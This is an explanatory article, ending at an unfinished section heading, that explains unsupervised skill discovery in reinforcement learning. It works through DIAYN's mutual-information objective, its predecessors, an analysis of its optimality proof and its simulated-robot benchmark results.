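# Learning skills without a reward: DIAYN, its successors, and what diverse skills guarantee

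## What does it mean to learn skills without a reward?

Unsupervised skill discovery is a branch of reinforcement learning in which an agent learns a set of distinct behaviours before anyone gives it a task. *Diversity Is All You Need* (Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues, 2018) introduced DIAYN, the best-known method. It reported that simulated robots learned to run, hop and flip, although no reward favoured any of those movements. The reward depended instead on whether an observer could tell, from the states a robot visited, which behaviour it was carrying out.

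### A robot with its reward removed

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. A standard test case is the Half Cheetah, a flat two-legged robot in a physics simulator. The Farama Foundation's *Half Cheetah* documentation describes a robot with nine body parts and eight joints, six of which the agent controls. Every 0.05 seconds of simulated time, the agent receives a *state*, here a list of 17 numbers for the positions and velocities of the body parts, and responds with an *action*, a list of six torques between −1 and 1. The agent's *policy* gives the probability of each action in each state. The simulator then computes the next state and a *reward*, a single number that here equals forward speed minus a small penalty for large torques. After 1,000 steps, or 50 simulated seconds, the *episode* ends and the robot starts again from roughly its original pose. Training adjusts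 the policy, usually a neural network, to increase the total reward per episode.

Without a reward, the robot's torques still have the same physical effects, but no state counts as better than another, so the training procedure has nothing to maximize. A reward-free method has to define its own quantity to maximize and compute it from the agent's experience alone.

Skill discovery also changes the policy by giving its network one extra input, a latent variable z, so the probability of action a in state s becomes π(a|s,z). In the simplest version, z is a whole number, say from 1 to 50. The agent draws z at random at the start of an episode and keeps it until the end. A *skill* is the behaviour the policy produces with z fixed, so one network can hold 50 skills. Under z = 7 the robot might trot forward, and under z = 8 it might lie on its back and kick. Before training, the weights are random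 and all 50 values produce much the same twitching.

Eysenbach and colleagues describe two stages. In the unsupervised stage, the agent learns skills by interacting with the environment without a reward. In the supervised stage, the agent is given a *downstream task*, which has a reward, and uses what it has learned to collect that reward sooner. It might run the skill that scores best, fine-tune that skill on the new reward, or train a second policy, a *meta-controller*, that decides which skill to run next.

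Learning skills before training on a task can help when the task's reward is sparse. A robot rewarded only for reaching a distant door gets no reward until it reaches the door by chance, which is more likely if it makes coherent movements than if it moves its joints at random. Learning skills first can also help when simulation takes little computation but a human must judge each evaluation of the reward. A formula that would replace the judge is hard to write, because agents find ways to score well on a formula without doing what its author intended. Eysenbach and colleagues add that in an unfamiliar environment a designer may not even know which tasks are possible, and that a set of discovered skills gives a partial answer.

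These reasons depend on an assumption about the first stage, which takes a great deal of interaction. Eysenbach and colleagues assume that this interaction is free or amortized over many later tasks, so they leave the pretraining steps out of their learning curves. *Reward-free Pretraining for Reinforcement Learning via Occupancy Coverage Maximization* (2026) relies on the same reasoning. It is reasonable for a simulator and a long list of tasks, but much weaker for a single task or a physical robot whose gears wear out.

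### Entropy and mutual information

To reward an agent for having distinguishable skills, one needs a number for how distinguishable they are. Information theory provides it. The *entropy* of a random variable Z measures average uncertainty about its value:

H(Z) = −Σ p(z) ln p(z)

With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. A variable with only one possible value has entropy 0, a fair coin has ln 2 ≈ 0.69 nats, and a fair choice among ten values has ln 10 ≈ 2.30. (Some authors use base-2 logarithms and count in bits; one bit is 0.69 nats.)

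*Mutual information* is the drop in uncertainty about one variable that comes from learning another. For skills Z and visited states S,

I(S;Z) = H(Z) − H(Z|S)

where H(Z|S) is the uncertainty about the skill that remains, on average, after one has seen a state.

Suppose a coin flip chooses between the robot's two skills, and an observer has to name the skill after seeing one state from the episode. Before seeing the state, the observer's uncertainty is 0.69 nats. If the first skill always keeps the robot on its feet and the second always keeps it on its back, the state identifies the skill. The remaining uncertainty is then 0, and the mutual information is 0.69 nats. If both skills visit the same states equally often, the uncertainty stays at 0.69 nats and the mutual information is 0. If each skill instead spends half its time in a crouch that both share and half in a posture of its own,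 seeing the crouch leaves the uncertainty at 0.69 nats, while seeing either of the other postures reduces it to 0. The remaining uncertainty averages 0.35 nats, so the mutual information is also 0.35 nats.

Mutual information is symmetric, so the same quantity also equals H(S) − H(S|Z). It is large when the skills together visit many different states but each skill visits only a predictable few. The first form, H(Z) − H(Z|S), is easier to compute because it requires only a guess about z, whereas the second requires the probability of each state, which is difficult to estimate when a state is a list of 17 continuous numbers or a camera image.

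With N equally likely skills, the mutual information cannot exceed ln N. It reaches that maximum when no two skills visit the same state, even if the states they visit are close together.

### From empowerment to a latent variable

The use of mutual information as a drive for agents is older than deep reinforcement learning. In 2005 Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, objected that designers had to write a new utility function for every system and every task, and looked for one that would serve them all. They noticed that players of Othello do well to keep many moves open, and that money and status are useful to people who do not yet know what they want. Their proposal, *empowerment*, measures how much an agent's actions can determine what it later observes. Formally, it is the largest mutual information obtainable between a sequence of n actions and the sensor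 reading that follows:

E = max I(A₁…Aₙ; Sₙ)

where the maximum runs over all ways of choosing the action sequence. Information theorists know this as the capacity of a communication channel, with actions as the message sent and the sensor reading as the message received. An agent with a hundred actions that all lead to the same observation has zero empowerment.

In a deterministic world, the formula reduces to counting the states the agent can reach and taking the logarithm. On an open grid, an agent that can step in four directions or stay put can reach 2n² + 2n + 1 cells in n steps. For five steps that makes 61 cells, so the empowerment is log₂ 61 ≈ 5.93 bits, or 4.11 nats. Klyubin and colleagues then added a box that the agent could push. Near the box, empowerment rose to as much as 7.79 bits, because the agent could now change the box's position as well as its own. When the agent's sensor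 did not register the box, empowerment was 5.93 bits everywhere.

That detail matters for later work built on the idea, because a reward that specifies no task can still depend on a human decision about what to observe. In *Empowerment*, a companion paper from the same year, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv give the example of a reader who can turn a page with either hand. Turning it with the left or the right hand counts as one action if the sensor registers only which page is open, but as two if it also registers the hands.

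Computing empowerment exactly took a lot of computation, because the usual method, the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, works through the possible action sequences and states one by one, and the number of sequences grows exponentially with their length. Mohamed and Rezende (2015), in *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the exact calculation with a *variational lower bound*, a computable number that never exceeds the true mutual information. They trained a neural network to infer, from the first and last state, which actions the agent had taken in between. The more accurate the network's probabilities, the closer the bound is to the true value. With this method, they could work directly from images. In one test, lava spread through a maze, and the agent, whose only reward was empowerment, walled itself off from the lava.

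Two features of empowerment made it hard to use for learning skills. First, it assigns a value to each state, so an agent that maximises it moves towards states from which it can reach many outcomes. Belikov (2026) points out in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* that such an agent can then remain in a small area as long as it has plenty of states to switch between. Second, the action sequences are *open-loop*, meaning the calculation assumes that the agent chooses all n actions in advance and carries them out whatever happens on the way.

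Gregor, Rezende and Wierstra (2016), in *Variational Intrinsic Control*, removed the second difficulty by replacing the action sequence with an *option*, Ω. This is a label that the agent feeds to its policy, which then chooses each action based on the current state and eventually chooses to stop. Later skill-learning methods share this basic design, and Ω is the latent variable z under another name. They compare using options to driving, because people cross a city by car every day but nobody could do it by fixing every turn of the wheel beforehand. In a noisy 25-by-25 grid of four rooms, open-loop behaviour of 25 steps gave the agent reliable control over the equivalent of 4.7 end states, compared with 45.9 for closed-loop options.

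Variational Intrinsic Control, or VIC, runs as follows. The agent draws an option Ω from a distribution p(Ω|s₀) over the options available in its starting state s₀, follows it, and stops in a final state s_f. An inference network q outputs the probability that Ω was the option, given where the agent began and ended. The agent then receives the reward

r = ln q(Ω|s₀,s_f) − ln p(Ω|s₀)

and the network q trains on the correct answer. With 30 equally likely options, −ln p is ln 30 ≈ 3.40. If q assigns probability 1 to the right option, the reward is 3.40 nats. If q does no better than chance, the reward is 0, and it turns negative when q favours the wrong option. The average of this reward is again a lower bound on the mutual information, this time between options and final states. In the grid world, 30 options trained this way each settled on a different small patch of the floor.

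VIC also learns p, the frequency with which the agent picks each option. Gregor and colleagues explain why with an example of three options. The first always leads to one state, and the second and third both lead to another, so the agent effectively has two choices. Picking the three options equally often yields 0.64 nats of mutual information, while picking the first half the time yields the maximum of 0.69.

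Gregor and colleagues reported that the method worked with a small set of options and a linear model, but failed with neural networks until they alternated between freezing the reward and freezing the policy. With a continuous range of options, only some runs succeeded. They also offered a second algorithm that drops the option label and treats each action as the choice to infer. This scaled better, though *Variational Intrinsic Control Revisited* (2020) later showed that its reward is biased in environments with randomness. Gregor and colleagues used this second algorithm in a small trial of the two-stage arrangement. In a grid of four rooms, an agent that had first explored without a goal learned to collect a reward markedly faster than one that had not.

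DIAYN went back to the explicit label. The same objective has since been used beyond robots. *UpSkill* (2026) applies it to language models to produce structured variety among their responses.

### How this differs from curiosity

Skill learning is only one way to train an agent without a task. In *Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents*, Kutscher, Keller and colleagues (2026) trained simulated fruit flies with 20 internal rewards and sorted these into families without strict boundaries. *Curiosity* methods, such as the Intrinsic Curiosity Module and Random Network Distillation, base the reward on a predictive model, often on its errors, so the agent seeks out what it cannot yet predict. *Entropy* methods reward the agent for visiting a wide spread of states, whether or not it could have predicted them. *Competency* methods, which include empowerment, VIC and DIAYN, base the reward on how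 much the agent controls what it observes.

The most practical difference is what remains after training. Eysenbach and colleagues observe that earlier work on intrinsic motivation learns a single policy, whereas DIAYN learns many. A curiosity-driven Half Cheetah might pass through every posture its joints allow, but its policy has no input for selecting one of those postures again. A skill-learning agent's policy takes z as an input, which selects the skill to run.

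The methods also differ in how they treat events outside the agent's control. Gregor and colleagues built a world in which each observation was a pair of handwritten digits. The agent's actions could change which digits appeared, while the simulator chose the handwriting at random. There were 60,000² possible images but only 100 pairs of digits to control, and the agent learned to control the equivalent of 99.5 of them. It gained nothing from changes in the handwriting, because its actions couldn't affect them. A bonus for unfamiliar images would have kept rewarding the agent almost indefinitely.

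A curiosity reward is better than VIC's reward at encouraging an agent to explore new states. A state that the agent has never visited is hard to predict, so a prediction-error reward is high and draws the agent back. VIC's inference network hasn't been trained on that state either and probably predicts the wrong option, so the agent receives a low reward for reaching it. Gregor and colleagues reported this flaw in their first algorithm, which distinguished the options well enough in familiar regions but seemed to fail to push into new ones.

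## How does DIAYN turn distinguishability into a reward?

DIAYN's reward has the same form as the one in Variational Intrinsic Control: the log-probability that a network assigns to the right skill, minus the log-probability of drawing that skill. But Eysenbach and colleagues apply the network to every state instead of only the last one, give the policy a bonus for acting randomly, and draw all skills equally often throughout training.

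### The objective, term by term

Write S for a state the agent visits during an episode, A for the action it takes there, and Z for the skill it is running. DIAYN maximizes

F = I(S;Z) + H(A|S) − I(A;Z|S)

The mutual information I(S;Z) is high when seeing a state reveals the skill. H(A|S) is the uncertainty about the next action given the state but not the skill. It is high when the skills, taken together, might take almost any action in a given state. I(A;Z|S) measures how much the action reveals about the skill when the state is already known. This term is subtracted, so the objective is lower when only their actions tell skills apart.

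DIAYN identifies skills from states rather than actions because many differences between actions have no effect on the world. Eysenbach and colleagues give the example of a robot arm gripping a cup: if the cup doesn't move, an onlooker can't tell how hard the arm is squeezing. Fifty skills could each press a motionless robot into the floor with a slightly different torque, and a network that received the torques would identify all fifty. In *Variational Option Discovery Algorithms*, Achiam, Edwards and colleagues (2018) hid the actions from their network because an agent could otherwise signal its label through its actions and ignore the environment.

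The objective becomes simpler once both mutual informations are written as differences of entropies:

I(S;Z) = H(Z) − H(Z|S)

I(A;Z|S) = H(A|S) − H(A|S,Z)

After substitution, H(A|S) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels:

F = H(Z) − H(Z|S) + H(A|S,Z)

H(Z) depends only on how often the agent draws each skill, and it is highest when the agent draws all skills equally often. The policy lowers H(Z|S) by visiting different states under different skills. H(A|S,Z) measures how random the actions are within a single skill. If the set of actions is finite and each skill always picks the same action in a given state, H(A|S,Z) is zero and F equals the mutual information I(S;Z).

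Randomness within a skill matters because, without it, two skills can be distinguishable even if they barely differ. Suppose one skill holds the robot at a certain spot and another holds it a centimetre to the left. An observer can tell them apart perfectly if their actions are precise, but with some noise each skill strays into the other's states and the observer starts to make mistakes. Eysenbach and colleagues argue that a skill has to keep well away from the others to act randomly and still be recognizable. How strongly this pushes skills apart depends on the weight given to randomness.

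### Replacing the unknown probability

Computing H(Z|S) requires p(z|s), the true probability that skill z is running when the agent is in state s. By Bayes' rule, this depends on how often each skill visits that state, which nobody can count when states are continuous. DIAYN therefore trains a *discriminator*, a network q(z|s) that takes a state and outputs a probability for each skill. The agent drew z itself, so every state it visits is already labeled with the correct skill, and training the discriminator is ordinary classification.

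Using q in place of p can lower the objective but never raise it. The proof uses Jensen's inequality, by which the average of a logarithm is at most the logarithm of the average. For any state s,

Σ p(z|s) ln [q(z|s) / p(z|s)] ≤ ln Σ q(z|s) = ln 1 = 0

On average, then, ln q(z|s) is no larger than ln p(z|s), and

F ≥ H(A|S,Z) + E[ln q(z|s) − ln p(z)]

where E averages over skills drawn from p(z) and over the states each skill visits. The right-hand side is the variational lower bound.

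For example, if two skills are equally likely at first and have true probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 given a state, seeing that state removes 0.19 of the initial 0.69 nats of uncertainty about the skill. The bound reaches 0.19 only when the discriminator outputs the true probabilities. It falls to 0.10 for an underconfident discriminator that outputs 0.6 and 0.4, and to 0.05 for an overconfident one that outputs 0.95 and 0.05.

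Training the discriminator therefore tightens the bound, and training the policy raises it by making the skills easier to recognize. Because both networks increase the same quantity, Eysenbach and colleagues call this a cooperative game. They contrast it with adversarial methods, in which one network gains what another loses and training often becomes unstable. They do not prove that neural networks trained this way converge, and they note that standard reinforcement learning algorithms lack such a proof too.

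### One pass through the training loop

The bound averages a quantity that one can compute at each state, so DIAYN uses that quantity as the reward:

r = ln q(z|s) − ln p(z)

This is the *pseudo-reward*. It takes the place of the task reward, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm does the rest.

Suppose the Half Cheetah is learning 50 skills. At the start of an episode, the agent draws z = 7 and the simulator puts the robot in its starting pose. The policy network receives the 17 numbers of the state and a list of 50 entries with a 1 in seventh place and zeros elsewhere. It outputs a probability distribution over torques, from which the agent draws an action, and the simulator computes the next state. The discriminator receives that next state, but not z, and outputs 50 probabilities, one for each skill. Its probability for skill 7 determines the agent's reward. One update then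 changes the policy to increase this reward, and another changes the discriminator to give skill 7 a higher probability in that state. The loop repeats for up to 1,000 steps, then the agent draws a new z.

DIAYN updates its policy with soft actor-critic, an algorithm that Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues introduced in *Soft Actor-Critic* (2018). The algorithm trains a critic network to estimate the future reward and entropy that follow from an action. It also trains an actor network (the policy) to favour actions with high estimates while keeping some randomness in its choices. It stores past steps and learns from them repeatedly, so it needs less new experience than algorithms that use each step once.

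With 50 equally likely skills, −ln p(z) is ln 50, or 3.91, and the reward depends on the discriminator's probability for the correct skill as follows:

| Probability q(z\|s) | Reward in nats |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3.91 |
| 0.9 | 3.81 |
| 0.5 | 3.22 |
| 0.02 (chance) | 0 |
| 0.005 | −1.39 |

The reward cannot exceed 3.91 nats, but it has no lower limit, because ln q goes to negative infinity as q approaches zero. Raising q from chance to 0.5 adds 3.22 nats, while raising it from 0.5 to 1 adds only 0.69. A skill that the discriminator already recognizes with probability 0.9 can gain at most 0.11 nats per step by moving further from the others, which is one reason distinct skills can end up covering little of the state space.

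### Scoring every state

Variational Intrinsic Control computes a single reward at the end of each episode, so after 1,000 actions the learning algorithm has to work out which of them helped the network recognize the skill from the final state. DIAYN computes a reward at every step, so the agent learns much sooner which movements made its skill recognizable.

Achiam and colleagues tested the difference by comparing their own versions of both methods and VALOR, a third method that they designed, on a point-shaped agent and three simulated robots. They trained all three methods with the same simple learning algorithm instead of soft actor-critic. The methods performed similarly on their measures, but DIAYN learned faster, which they attribute to its denser reward. They caution that the comparison is not definitive, because many design details could change it and judging the variety of behaviours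 is partly subjective.

Because the discriminator scores each state separately, it can't use the order in which the agent visited them. For example, a point-shaped agent whose state contains only its position might have two skills, one that circles a track clockwise and one that circles it anticlockwise, both at constant speed. Any given position is equally likely under either skill, so the discriminator can do no better than assign each skill a probability of one half. The average reward is therefore zero at best, even though a person watching for a few seconds could tell the skills apart. VALOR's network reads 11 evenly spaced observations from the whole episode, so it can infer the direction. If the state also contains velocities, as the Half Cheetah's does, a single state is enough.

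DIAYN also discourages skills from sharing states. Belikov describes two skills that reach the same place by different routes. Their routes identify them, but by default DIAYN steers them away from the shared destination. Skills can still overlap, because the agent maximizes its total reward over an episode. Eysenbach and colleagues placed an agent in a narrow hallway leading to a large room, and its skills all passed through the hallway before spreading out in the room. In a 1,000-step episode with 50 skills, an agent that spends the first 100 steps in states that all skills visit equally loses at most a tenth of the possible reward.

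### The weight on randomness

In the derivation, the entropy of the actions and the mutual information have equal weight. In practice, Eysenbach and colleagues multiply the entropy term by a weight α = 0.1. DIAYN therefore maximizes a lower bound on I(S;Z) + 0.1 × H(A|S,Z) rather than on F.

The Half Cheetah shows what is at stake. Its six torques range from −1 to 1, so the highest possible entropy, reached when every combination of torques is equally likely, is 6 × ln 2 = 4.16 nats. The discriminator's reward for 50 skills has a ceiling of 3.91. At α = 1 the two would be of similar size, and a robot could earn about as much by thrashing at random as by being recognizable. At α = 0.1, complete randomness is worth 0.42 nats per step. At α = 10 it is worth 41.6, and being recognizable hardly matters. (These figures give only the upper end, since the entropy of a continuous action can fall below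 zero. A policy that becomes almost deterministic pays a growing penalty at any positive α.)

Eysenbach and colleagues tested the weight α on a point that controls its direction and speed inside a square box, and they plotted the resulting paths for α = 0.01, 1 and 10. At 0.01, the skills travelled far in different directions but left large parts of the box unexplored. At 1, they visited a wider range of states, and at 10, they were hard for the discriminator to tell apart. The plots don't include 0.1, the value used in all their experiments. They report that it gave a good trade-off between exploration and discriminability and the most stable learning.

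"Diversity Is All You Need" also tracked the two parts of the objective while the Half Cheetah learned 20 skills, in five runs with different random seeds. The action entropy levelled off early while the discriminator's log-probability for the right skill kept rising, so the skills became more distinct without the actions becoming deterministic. This is good evidence that the two parts can coexist at α = 0.1, but it comes from one robot and doesn't show that the randomness pushed the skills far apart.

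### Why the skills stay equally likely

DIAYN keeps p(z), the distribution it samples skills from, fixed and uniform, so each of 50 skills gets about one episode in 50. Variational Intrinsic Control can learn this distribution instead, so that it doesn't too often sample options that lead to the same place.

Eysenbach and colleagues found that learning the frequencies during training backfires. They call the problem the Matthew effect, after the sociologist Robert Merton's name for the tendency of those who already have much to receive more. Setting the derivative of the mutual information to zero gives the rule

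p(z) ∝ exp(E[ln q(z|s)])

where the average runs over the states that skill z visits. A skill that the discriminator recognizes easily therefore gets more episodes, and more episodes mean more training. Suppose that early on, ten of 50 skills have q near 0.9 and the other forty have q near 0.1. The rule makes each of the ten skills nine times as likely as each of the forty. They receive 69% of the episodes between them and improve further, while the forty rarely get a chance to become distinct.

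The entropy of the prior gives an *effective number of skills*, exp(H(Z)), which is 50 when 50 skills are equally likely. In the example just given, a single update lowers it to about 28. When Eysenbach and colleagues measured it during training on the Half Cheetah and two simple control problems, balancing a pole and driving an underpowered car up a hill, learning the prior lowered it about tenfold. In a separate test, the agent had to choose the skill that best reproduced a given trajectory. Across 600 trajectories, the version with a learned prior matched less closely than DIAYN, and a version with a lower entropy weight did slightly worse than DIAYN.

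This experiment tests the effect of learning the prior. It is weaker evidence about Variational Intrinsic Control as a whole, because Eysenbach and colleagues changed the prior in their own method rather than running the earlier one. Gregor and colleagues had mentioned that the prior could be fixed, and they used a fixed prior in their grid world with 30 options. Achiam and colleagues treat a fixed prior as the standard form of Variational Intrinsic Control.

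Achiam and colleagues found that a fixed uniform prior over many skills worked poorly for all three methods they tried, even with very large batches of experience. They got better results by starting with a few skills and adding more whenever the discriminator gave the correct skill a probability of about 0.86. Each increase multiplies the number of skills by 1.5 and adds one, so an agent that starts with 8 skills and has a limit of 64 moves to 13, 20, 31, 47 and then 64. The agent still draws uniformly from the current skills, so every skill continues to be trained. With this schedule, a single agent could learn up to hundreds of distinguishable behaviours.

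### Why staying alive pays

With a uniform prior, −ln p(z) is the same for every skill and state, so Achiam and colleagues conclude that one can drop it from the optimization. This is correct when all episodes have the same length, because the term then adds the same total to each. But in some environments an episode ends early if the robot falls over, so the agent's behaviour determines how many times it receives the constant.

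The Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, is such an environment. If the discriminator recognizes a skill with probability 0.5 at every step, the reward without the constant is ln 0.5 = −0.69 per step. The robot loses 693 nats if it stays up for 1,000 steps and only 7 if it falls after ten, so it learns to fall at once. With the constant, the reward is 3.22 per step, and the robot gets 3,219 nats for staying up the whole episode but only 32 for falling after ten steps.

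Eysenbach and colleagues give two justifications for keeping the term. For one, they imagine that the episode continues after the robot falls, leaving it stuck in a heap that looks the same under every skill. The discriminator could then do no better than chance, and ln q would be −3.91 at every step. Adding 3.91 raises the reward in the heap to zero, which is what the agent receives after an episode ends, so ending the episode no longer has an advantage over staying in the heap.

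The paper's other justification is that the reward is never negative if the discriminator does better than chance, so the agent has no reason to end the episode. This holds only on average, which is usually enough. A discriminator that beats chance on average can still be badly wrong about particular states, and if it gives the right skill a probability of 0.005, the reward is −1.39.

This incentive matters for interpreting the results, because in many environments an agent that survives has already done part of the task. In *Contrastive Intrinsic Control for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, Laskin, Liu and colleagues compared DIAYN on the Hopper with an agent that received a constant reward of 1 at every step. In the version where an episode ends when the robot loses its balance, the constant-reward agent scored higher on the benchmark task than DIAYN. In another version, where every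 episode lasts 1,000 steps, both scored close to zero, although a curiosity method did not.

The test measured one robot's task score, not the variety of its skills, and an agent with a constant reward has no reason to learn distinct skills. Still, the result suggests that a good score on the Hopper can come largely from the rule that ends the episode. Eysenbach and colleagues say that hopping or standing until time runs out is enough to score at least 1,000. The Half Cheetah's episodes always run to full length, so an incentive to keep the episode going can't explain its running and flipping.

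Whoever sets up the training also has to decide whether survival is desirable, which requires some knowledge of the task. For a car that must climb a hill, ending the episode early means success, and Eysenbach and colleagues note that one can remove the constant in such environments.

### Does the objective lead to broad coverage?

Eysenbach and colleagues worked out a case by hand to see what the objective favours when nothing goes wrong in training. An agent can move up, down, left or right on an N-by-N grid, and it stays where it is if it tries to leave. Episodes last forever, so only the long-run share of time in each cell matters. In their main text, they claim that the unique optimum is to divide the cells evenly between the skills, with each skill spending equal time in all of its cells.

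The proof in DIAYN's appendix doesn't support the word "unique". Lemma B.1 considers two skills and leaves out the entropy term. If one skill roams the top half of the grid and the other the bottom half, every cell identifies the skill, so H(Z|S) is 0 and the objective reaches its maximum, ln 2. The argument uses only the fact that the skills share no cells, so any other pair without overlap also reaches the maximum. For example, one skill could stay in the top-left corner by always moving up, while the other stays in the bottom-right corner by always moving down. This pair also scores ln 2, although it visits only two cells.

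Writing the mutual information as H(S) − H(S|Z) shows why. On a 10-by-10 grid, the two skills that each roam one half together visit all 100 cells equally, so H(S) is ln 100 = 4.61. Each skill spreads evenly over 50 cells, so H(S|Z) is ln 50 = 3.91, and the difference is ln 2 = 0.69. For the two corner skills, H(S) is also 0.69 and H(S|Z) is 0. Spreading out raises both entropies by the same amount, so the mutual information doesn't change.

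Any preference for spreading out must therefore come from the entropy term. The paper claims only that the even split is close to optimal for the objective that includes this term (Lemma B.2). With four moves available, the entropy of the actions can't exceed ln 4 = 1.39 nats. In most cells, a skill reaches this maximum by choosing all four moves equally often. In the row where the two halves meet, one of those moves would take it into the other skill's half, so in the paper the agent instead stays in place with probability 1/4.

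The four moves don't allow this, because the agent stays in place only when it runs into the outer edge of the grid, and the line between the halves is not an edge. (Gregor and colleagues' grid world did include a fifth action for staying put.) The paper's value for the entropy in these cells, ¾ ln 4, also doesn't fit the policy it describes. If staying put were an action, the policy would have four equally likely actions and an entropy of ln 4.

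The proof works with a different policy, which pairs neighbouring cells in the border row. From each of these cells, the agent moves to the other cell of the pair with probability 1/2, to its neighbour on the other side with probability 1/4, and away from the border with probability 1/4. At either end of the row, the move to the other side hits the outer edge and leaves the agent where it is. The agent is then as likely to move from one cell to another as to move back, so it still spends equal time in every cell. The entropy in a border cell is ½ ln 2 + ½ ln 4, which equals ¾ ln 4, the value in the paper. The lemma's conclusion therefore still holds. The even split falls short of the upper limit by at most ln 4/(2N), which shrinks as the grid grows.

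Being close to optimal does not single out the even split either. The same pairing works along the inner sides of a small square in a corner of the grid. For two skills on a 100-by-100 grid, with the entropy weight of 0.1 that DIAYN uses, the values are:

| What the two skills do | Share of cells visited | I(S;Z) | H(A\|S,Z) | Weighted objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each roams half the grid | 100% | 0.693 | 1.379 | 0.831 |
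| Each roams a 10-by-10 square in its own corner | 2% | 0.693 | 1.317 | 0.825 |
| Each stays in its own corner cell | 0.02% | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.762 |

The entropy term favours the skills that cover the whole grid, but their advantage over skills that never visit 98% of it is less than 1% of the objective. (A skill that stays in its corner still has some entropy because it can alternate between the two moves that the walls block.) A learning algorithm that works from noisy estimates could easily miss a difference this small.

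The entropy term also affects where skills divide the space. Only cells along a border lose entropy, so the objective is higher when borders are short. On a grid 4 cells wide and 10 cells long, it is higher when the border crosses the short side and touches 4 cells of each skill than when it runs the long way and touches 10. Eysenbach and colleagues point out that skills in two rooms joined by a doorway would divide at the doorway, even though the objective includes no description of the rooms.

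*When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) examines the exact optimum in a different environment, which has five states. One of the agent's possible first actions reveals a hidden bit that determines how the environment behaves, and the others reveal nothing about it. In the least favourable version of this environment, every set of skills that maximizes DIAYN's objective reads the bit at most half the time. This result concerns the exact mutual information, so it doesn't predict what a learned discriminator would produce. It does show that an agent can maximize the objective without reading an available fact about its environment, because the objective rewards states for what they reveal about the skill.

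## What did DIAYN's skills do in simulation?

Under DIAYN's objective, two skills that each roam a small corner of a grid score almost as well as two that cover all of it, so finding out what the skills do in practice requires training them. Eysenbach and colleagues did this in 2018 in six main environments, from a point in a box to a four-legged robot whose state has 111 numbers. They kept the soft actor-critic settings of Haarnoja and colleagues but increased the networks' hidden units from 128 to 300, because learning many distinct skills required the extra capacity.

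### Balancing, running, flipping and falling

The test of the entropy weight showed that the skills in the box could travel far in different directions. DIAYN learned 50 skills in each of the next two environments, which are classic control problems with a clear criterion for success.

In the inverted pendulum problem, the agent moves the base of a pole to keep the pole upright. At the start of training no skill could do this, and by the end about half could. Some of these skills held the pole still, each at a different place along the track, while others moved back and forth over different distances and at different rhythms. The pseudo-reward should produce this variety, because the discriminator has trouble distinguishing two skills that balance the pole at the same spot.

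In the mountain car problem, an underpowered car has to rock back and forth in a valley to build up enough speed to climb the hill. Several skills reached the top. Most of these reversed first, while others drove forwards and rolled back before climbing. Other skills never left the valley, and some scored very badly on the benchmark reward. The spread of scores across the 50 skills widened during training.

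The Half Cheetah learned to run forwards and backwards, do backflips, tiptoe, glide, inch backwards, flop onto its nose and scoot along on it. Most of its skills kept it moving instead of settling into a pose. Eysenbach and colleagues believe it was not widely known that the robot could move in some of these ways. They take this as a sign that designers can't imagine everything an agent could learn, which is an argument against writing a reward for each behaviour in advance.

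The Hopper has one leg and three joints. Its skills included hopping forwards, backwards and in place, shuffling backwards, leaning forwards and diving forwards. Some simply fell over. According to the *Hopper* page in the documentation for Gymnasium, a widely used library of test environments, an episode ends when the torso drops to 0.7 metres or tilts by 0.2 radians, about 11 degrees. A dive therefore ends the episode almost at once and loses nearly all the pseudo-reward that a recognizable skill earns by staying up. Because the falling skills score poorly on DIAYN's own objective, they probably result from incomplete training. The termination rule also helped produce the livelier skills, since *Can we hop in general?* (2024) obtained only static poses from DIAYN on a Hopper whose episodes continue after a fall.

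The Ant has four legs and eight joints and can move anywhere on a flat floor. It learned to walk in four directions, turn in place and flip onto its back. Most of its walking skills followed arcs rather than straight lines. According to Gymnasium's *Ant*, the robot's state by default includes its orientation and velocity but not its position on the floor. A discriminator that reads this state can recognize how the robot is moving but not how far it has travelled, and the resulting reward doesn't favor straight paths over curved ones.

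Eysenbach and colleagues also measured how far each skill moved the three robots forwards or backwards. The learned skills travelled further than untrained ones, so the discriminator wasn't just detecting tiny differences between 50 skills that barely moved the robot. These distances give little indication of how much of the floor the Ant's skills covered together.

### What the benchmark scores measure

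After training, Eysenbach and colleagues scored every skill with its robot's standard benchmark reward for running forwards. They compared the results with scores that earlier studies reported for standard algorithms trained directly on that reward.

| Robot | DIAYN's skills | Standard algorithms trained on the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper | from under 100 to at least 1,000 | 1,000 to 3,000 |
| Half Cheetah | about −100 for flips and nose flops, far higher for running forwards, far lower for running backwards | 1,000 to 5,000 |
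| Ant | none above 1,000 | 700 to 2,000 |

The Hopper's scores are less impressive than they look, because the robot can earn about 1,000 points by standing still. It gets 1 point for each step it stays upright, plus its forward speed in metres per second, minus a tiny penalty for torque. An episode lasts at most 1,000 steps, or 8 simulated seconds. To score 3,000, the robot must stay upright for the whole episode and average 2 metres per second. To reach 3,800, Gymnasium's reward threshold for the task, it must average 2.8.

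The Hopper skills that hopped or stood for the whole episode scored at least 1,000. Those that hopped forwards aggressively or dived backwards scored between 100 and 1,000, presumably because they fell before the episode ended. Those that fell immediately scored less than 100. So the best skills reached the bottom of the range for trained algorithms, but a Hopper can reach it without moving forwards.

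The Ant benchmark gives so much reward for survival that doing nothing is a strong strategy. The robot gets 1 point per step as long as the height of its torso stays between 0.2 and 1 metre. An untrained policy barely moves the legs and scores close to 1,000, which is better than some algorithms trained on the reward. The benchmark also subtracts half the sum of the squared torques, so an Ant that drives all eight joints at half strength loses 0.5 × 8 × 0.25 = 1 point per step, which cancels its survival bonus. Walking forwards at 1 metre per second would make up for that loss, but an Ant that walks in a full circle ends where it started and gets no net reward for forward movement. This explains how DIAYN's Ant could learn to walk and still score lower than an untrained one.

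The Half Cheetah gives the best evidence of the three, because its benchmark has no survival bonus. An untrained cheetah scores near zero because it hardly moves. Skills that ran in place, flopped or flipped scored about −100, because the benchmark penalizes torque and they made no forward progress. Only running forwards can earn a high score, and some skills ran fast enough to get one.

### What it means to solve a task without its reward

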